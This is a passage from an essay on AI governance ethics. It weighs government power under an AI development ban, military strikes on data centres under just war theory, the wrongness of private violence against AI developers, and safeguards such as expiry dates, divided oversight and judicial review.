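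*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that governments already ban dangerous technologies, such as chemical weapons, and calls one more restricted research programme "a drop in the bucket" for them. They stress that treaties should bind governments too. This reply suits a halt in which nobody builds superintelligence, because a government barred from building it gains much less from a ban than one that takes over the companies' work. The reply also helps defend ordinary licensing, where the regulator builds nothing, but not a single project that builds AI on everyone's behalf.

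The same supplement correctly says that nuclear treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism, but nuclear secrecy still gave officials power over people who disagreed with them. In 1954 the US government withdrew Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. It formally reversed the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. A research ban could give officials similar power over scientists who thought they were exaggerating the danger of AI, even if the ban applied to governments too.

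Unrestricted development also concentrates power. A company or state that reached superintelligence first might gain an advantage that no election or army could undo. Carlsmith notes that slowing down could leave more time to build checks on such power. He also notes that countries may want a restriction to stop a rival from dominating them, even if they doubt AI would escape control. This is a good argument for a licence, or a cap that binds every leading developer. It counts against letting one country continue while it restricts the rest, because that country would be more likely to dominate the others.

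### Striking data centres

Military force is the most controversial means of enforcement. In 2023, Yudkowsky proposed in *TIME* that governments agree to end large AI training runs and enforce the ban even against countries outside the agreement. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) quotes his advice to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky also thought that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training. A country that had never joined the agreement would not have broken a promise, so only the danger it posed could justify striking it.

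Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a different arrangement, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, rivals would sabotage its project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and escalate to bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat would deter states from trying, much as nuclear weapons deter attack. Unlike Yudkowsky's strike, which would enforce a common ban, this scheme could operate between rivals who had not agreed to one.

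Under just war theory, the main tradition of thought about when states may fight, force must have a just cause, be a last resort, be proportionate, have a reasonable prospect of success and be properly authorised. An attack on a data centre is hard to justify under the first condition because nobody in the target country has attacked anyone. Many just war theorists accept force against an imminent attack but reject preventive force, which aims to stop a more distant one.

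In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue against a complete ban on preventive force. They argue that someone who wrongfully imposes a dire risk on others may be liable to force before any attack is imminent, and compare this to laws against conspiracy. A project likely to kill everyone could meet this standard. But a general fear of AI would not be enough, and a vague account of the danger would be a poor reason to bomb anyone. Silk complained in 2023 that researchers hadn't explained how a chatbot would lead to catastrophe.

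The deterrence scheme has a weaker justification for force, because a rival's bid for dominance would be enough to trigger it. Fear of a growing rival has led to many unjust wars. A state would also have little standing to punish a rival for taking a risk that the state was taking too. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids this inconsistency, since the countries enforcing the ban would have stopped their own projects.

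The principle of last resort requires governments to try diplomacy, sanctions and refusing to sell chips before using force, if any of these could work in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's sequence helps because it puts less destructive attacks first, and disabling a cooling system is better than bombing the building. But waiting can make force useless. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer may have copied it elsewhere, so an effective strike has to come during training or earlier, when officials know least about what the model could do.

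Proportionality counts harm to people who live near the data centre, but the greatest danger of a strike is war between nuclear powers. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and a strike has a 50% chance of preventing this. The strike would save 400 million lives in expectation. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. If the strike had more than an 8% chance of causing a war that deadly, it would kill more people than it saved in expectation. If the project had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, that threshold would fall to 0.8%.

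Someone who cares about future generations could accept a higher risk, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. But officials would have to judge both the danger from AI and the likely reaction of a frightened enemy, and they can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk on current evidence. A strike on China or Russia would therefore be extremely hard to justify. Striking a remote facility in a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would at least avoid the worst danger.

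A strike might also fail. In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has studied Iraq's programme, argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret effort to build a bomb. AI developers would keep their knowledge after losing a data centre and might hide the next one better. Carlsmith calls deterrence by sabotage "dangerously unstable" because it depends on countries being unable to defend their projects, though he sees it as an advantage that it needs no world authority. He also suggests that treaty members could build approved data centres where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. This might make promises more credible, but it would make a surprise attack easier.

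The deterrence scheme does worst on the condition of proper authority, because each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far. The American government made a similar judgement about Iraq's weapons in 2003 and was wrong. Buchanan and Keohane would require a state to show others its evidence before using preventive force, and would have an impartial body check its claims afterwards. A state that had misled the others would face penalties. They consider removing the UN Security Council veto for such decisions, and letting a coalition of democracies decide if the Council fails to act. The MIRI draft would also need similar safeguards, because otherwise the United States and China would be judging evidence about their own competitors.

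Yudkowsky's proposal could pass these tests in the rare case where the evidence was very strong, other measures had failed and a strike would not risk a wider war. The general policy of fearing war less than a violation can't pass them, because adopting it means deciding before anyone has seen the evidence. Sabotage under the deterrence scheme might be justified to stop an imminent catastrophe, but not just to keep a rival from winning. Neither problem is an objection to a domestic licence, which a government can enforce with inspections, fines and trials.

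### Why private violence is different

If building frontier AI is like playing Russian roulette with other people's lives, someone might infer that individuals may attack developers, just as a bystander may stop the gunman. Yudkowsky has rejected violence by individuals, distinguishing it from the lawful force of states. The distinction is sound, and it doesn't depend on governments being wiser than everyone else.

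The bystander can see the gun, has no time to call the police and can end the danger by stopping one man. Someone who attacked an AI researcher would be relying on a disputed prediction. Even if the attacker was right about the danger, the attack would fail the test of last resort, because courts, elections and peaceful protest would be available, and the test of success, because the company would replace the researcher and continue. Between 1978 and 1995, Ted Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs in a campaign against modern technology, but technology continued to develop.

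Under lawful enforcement, people also know in advance what they must do to avoid penalties. A company can apply for a licence or stop a prohibited training run, and it can challenge an accusation in court. A private attacker makes the rule, decides who has broken it and carries out the punishment. If everyone who feared AI could do this, the most reckless or mistaken of them would decide when violence began. If 1,000 people each independently had a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that they should attack, at least one almost certainly would.

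This argument is just as strong when a government refuses to regulate AI. The refusal may be a serious wrong, and people may protest, strike or resign over it, but it doesn't give individuals the right to use force. Violence would also make a treaty harder to reach, since governments would have to protect developers from attack while trying to persuade the public that restrictions were safe and lawful.

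### Safeguards that would help

Expiry dates help limit surveillance because officials can otherwise easily keep powers after the reason for them has gone. A chip cap could remain while the power to interview researchers lapsed every two years unless legislators voted to renew it. The government should also have to delete records it no longer needs. But renewal is a weak check if the public doesn't know what legislators are renewing. Congress extended the law behind the US government's mass collection of phone records several times while the programme was secret. Edward Snowden revealed it in 2013, and when the law next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

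Equipment that can do only its official task is a better safeguard than a promise not to misuse more capable equipment. Barnett suggests chips that report their location. A chip designed to report only its location and how much computation it had done would let inspectors detect a large training run without seeing what a customer had written. Engineers would have to secure the chip against tampering and against a government that wanted to add a way to read other data.

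Dividing oversight makes abuse harder because several bodies would have to take part. Carlsmith suggests divided oversight, expiry dates and transparency for international restrictions. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system might release information only if several independent parties agreed. One body could collect evidence of a violation and another could decide on a response, and neither should build frontier AI. Countries without frontier laboratories should also have some of the votes, because the United States and China share an interest in staying ahead of everyone else. Including these countries could delay a decision by days or weeks, but that would not make a slow training run much more dangerous.

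Judicial review lets someone challenge a decision that officials have already made. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the European Union's freezing of a Saudi businessman's assets because he had not been able to see or answer the evidence against him. The EU had frozen them to carry out a decision of the UN Security Council, which created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review such cases. A researcher whom a treaty body accused of secret work would need at least as much protection, and a lawyer who could examine classified evidence for her.

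A court protects people less when it hears only from officials. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that reviews requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 33,900. Its defenders say that judges often made the government change a request before approving it, so the number of rejections understates their influence. A similar court for AI should still include an independent advocate who argues against each request, because a researcher can't object to surveillance she doesn't know about.

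These courts could do little about an airstrike after it had happened. A judge can order officials to return a computer or stop reading someone's messages, but cannot bring back night-shift workers killed in a strike on a data centre.
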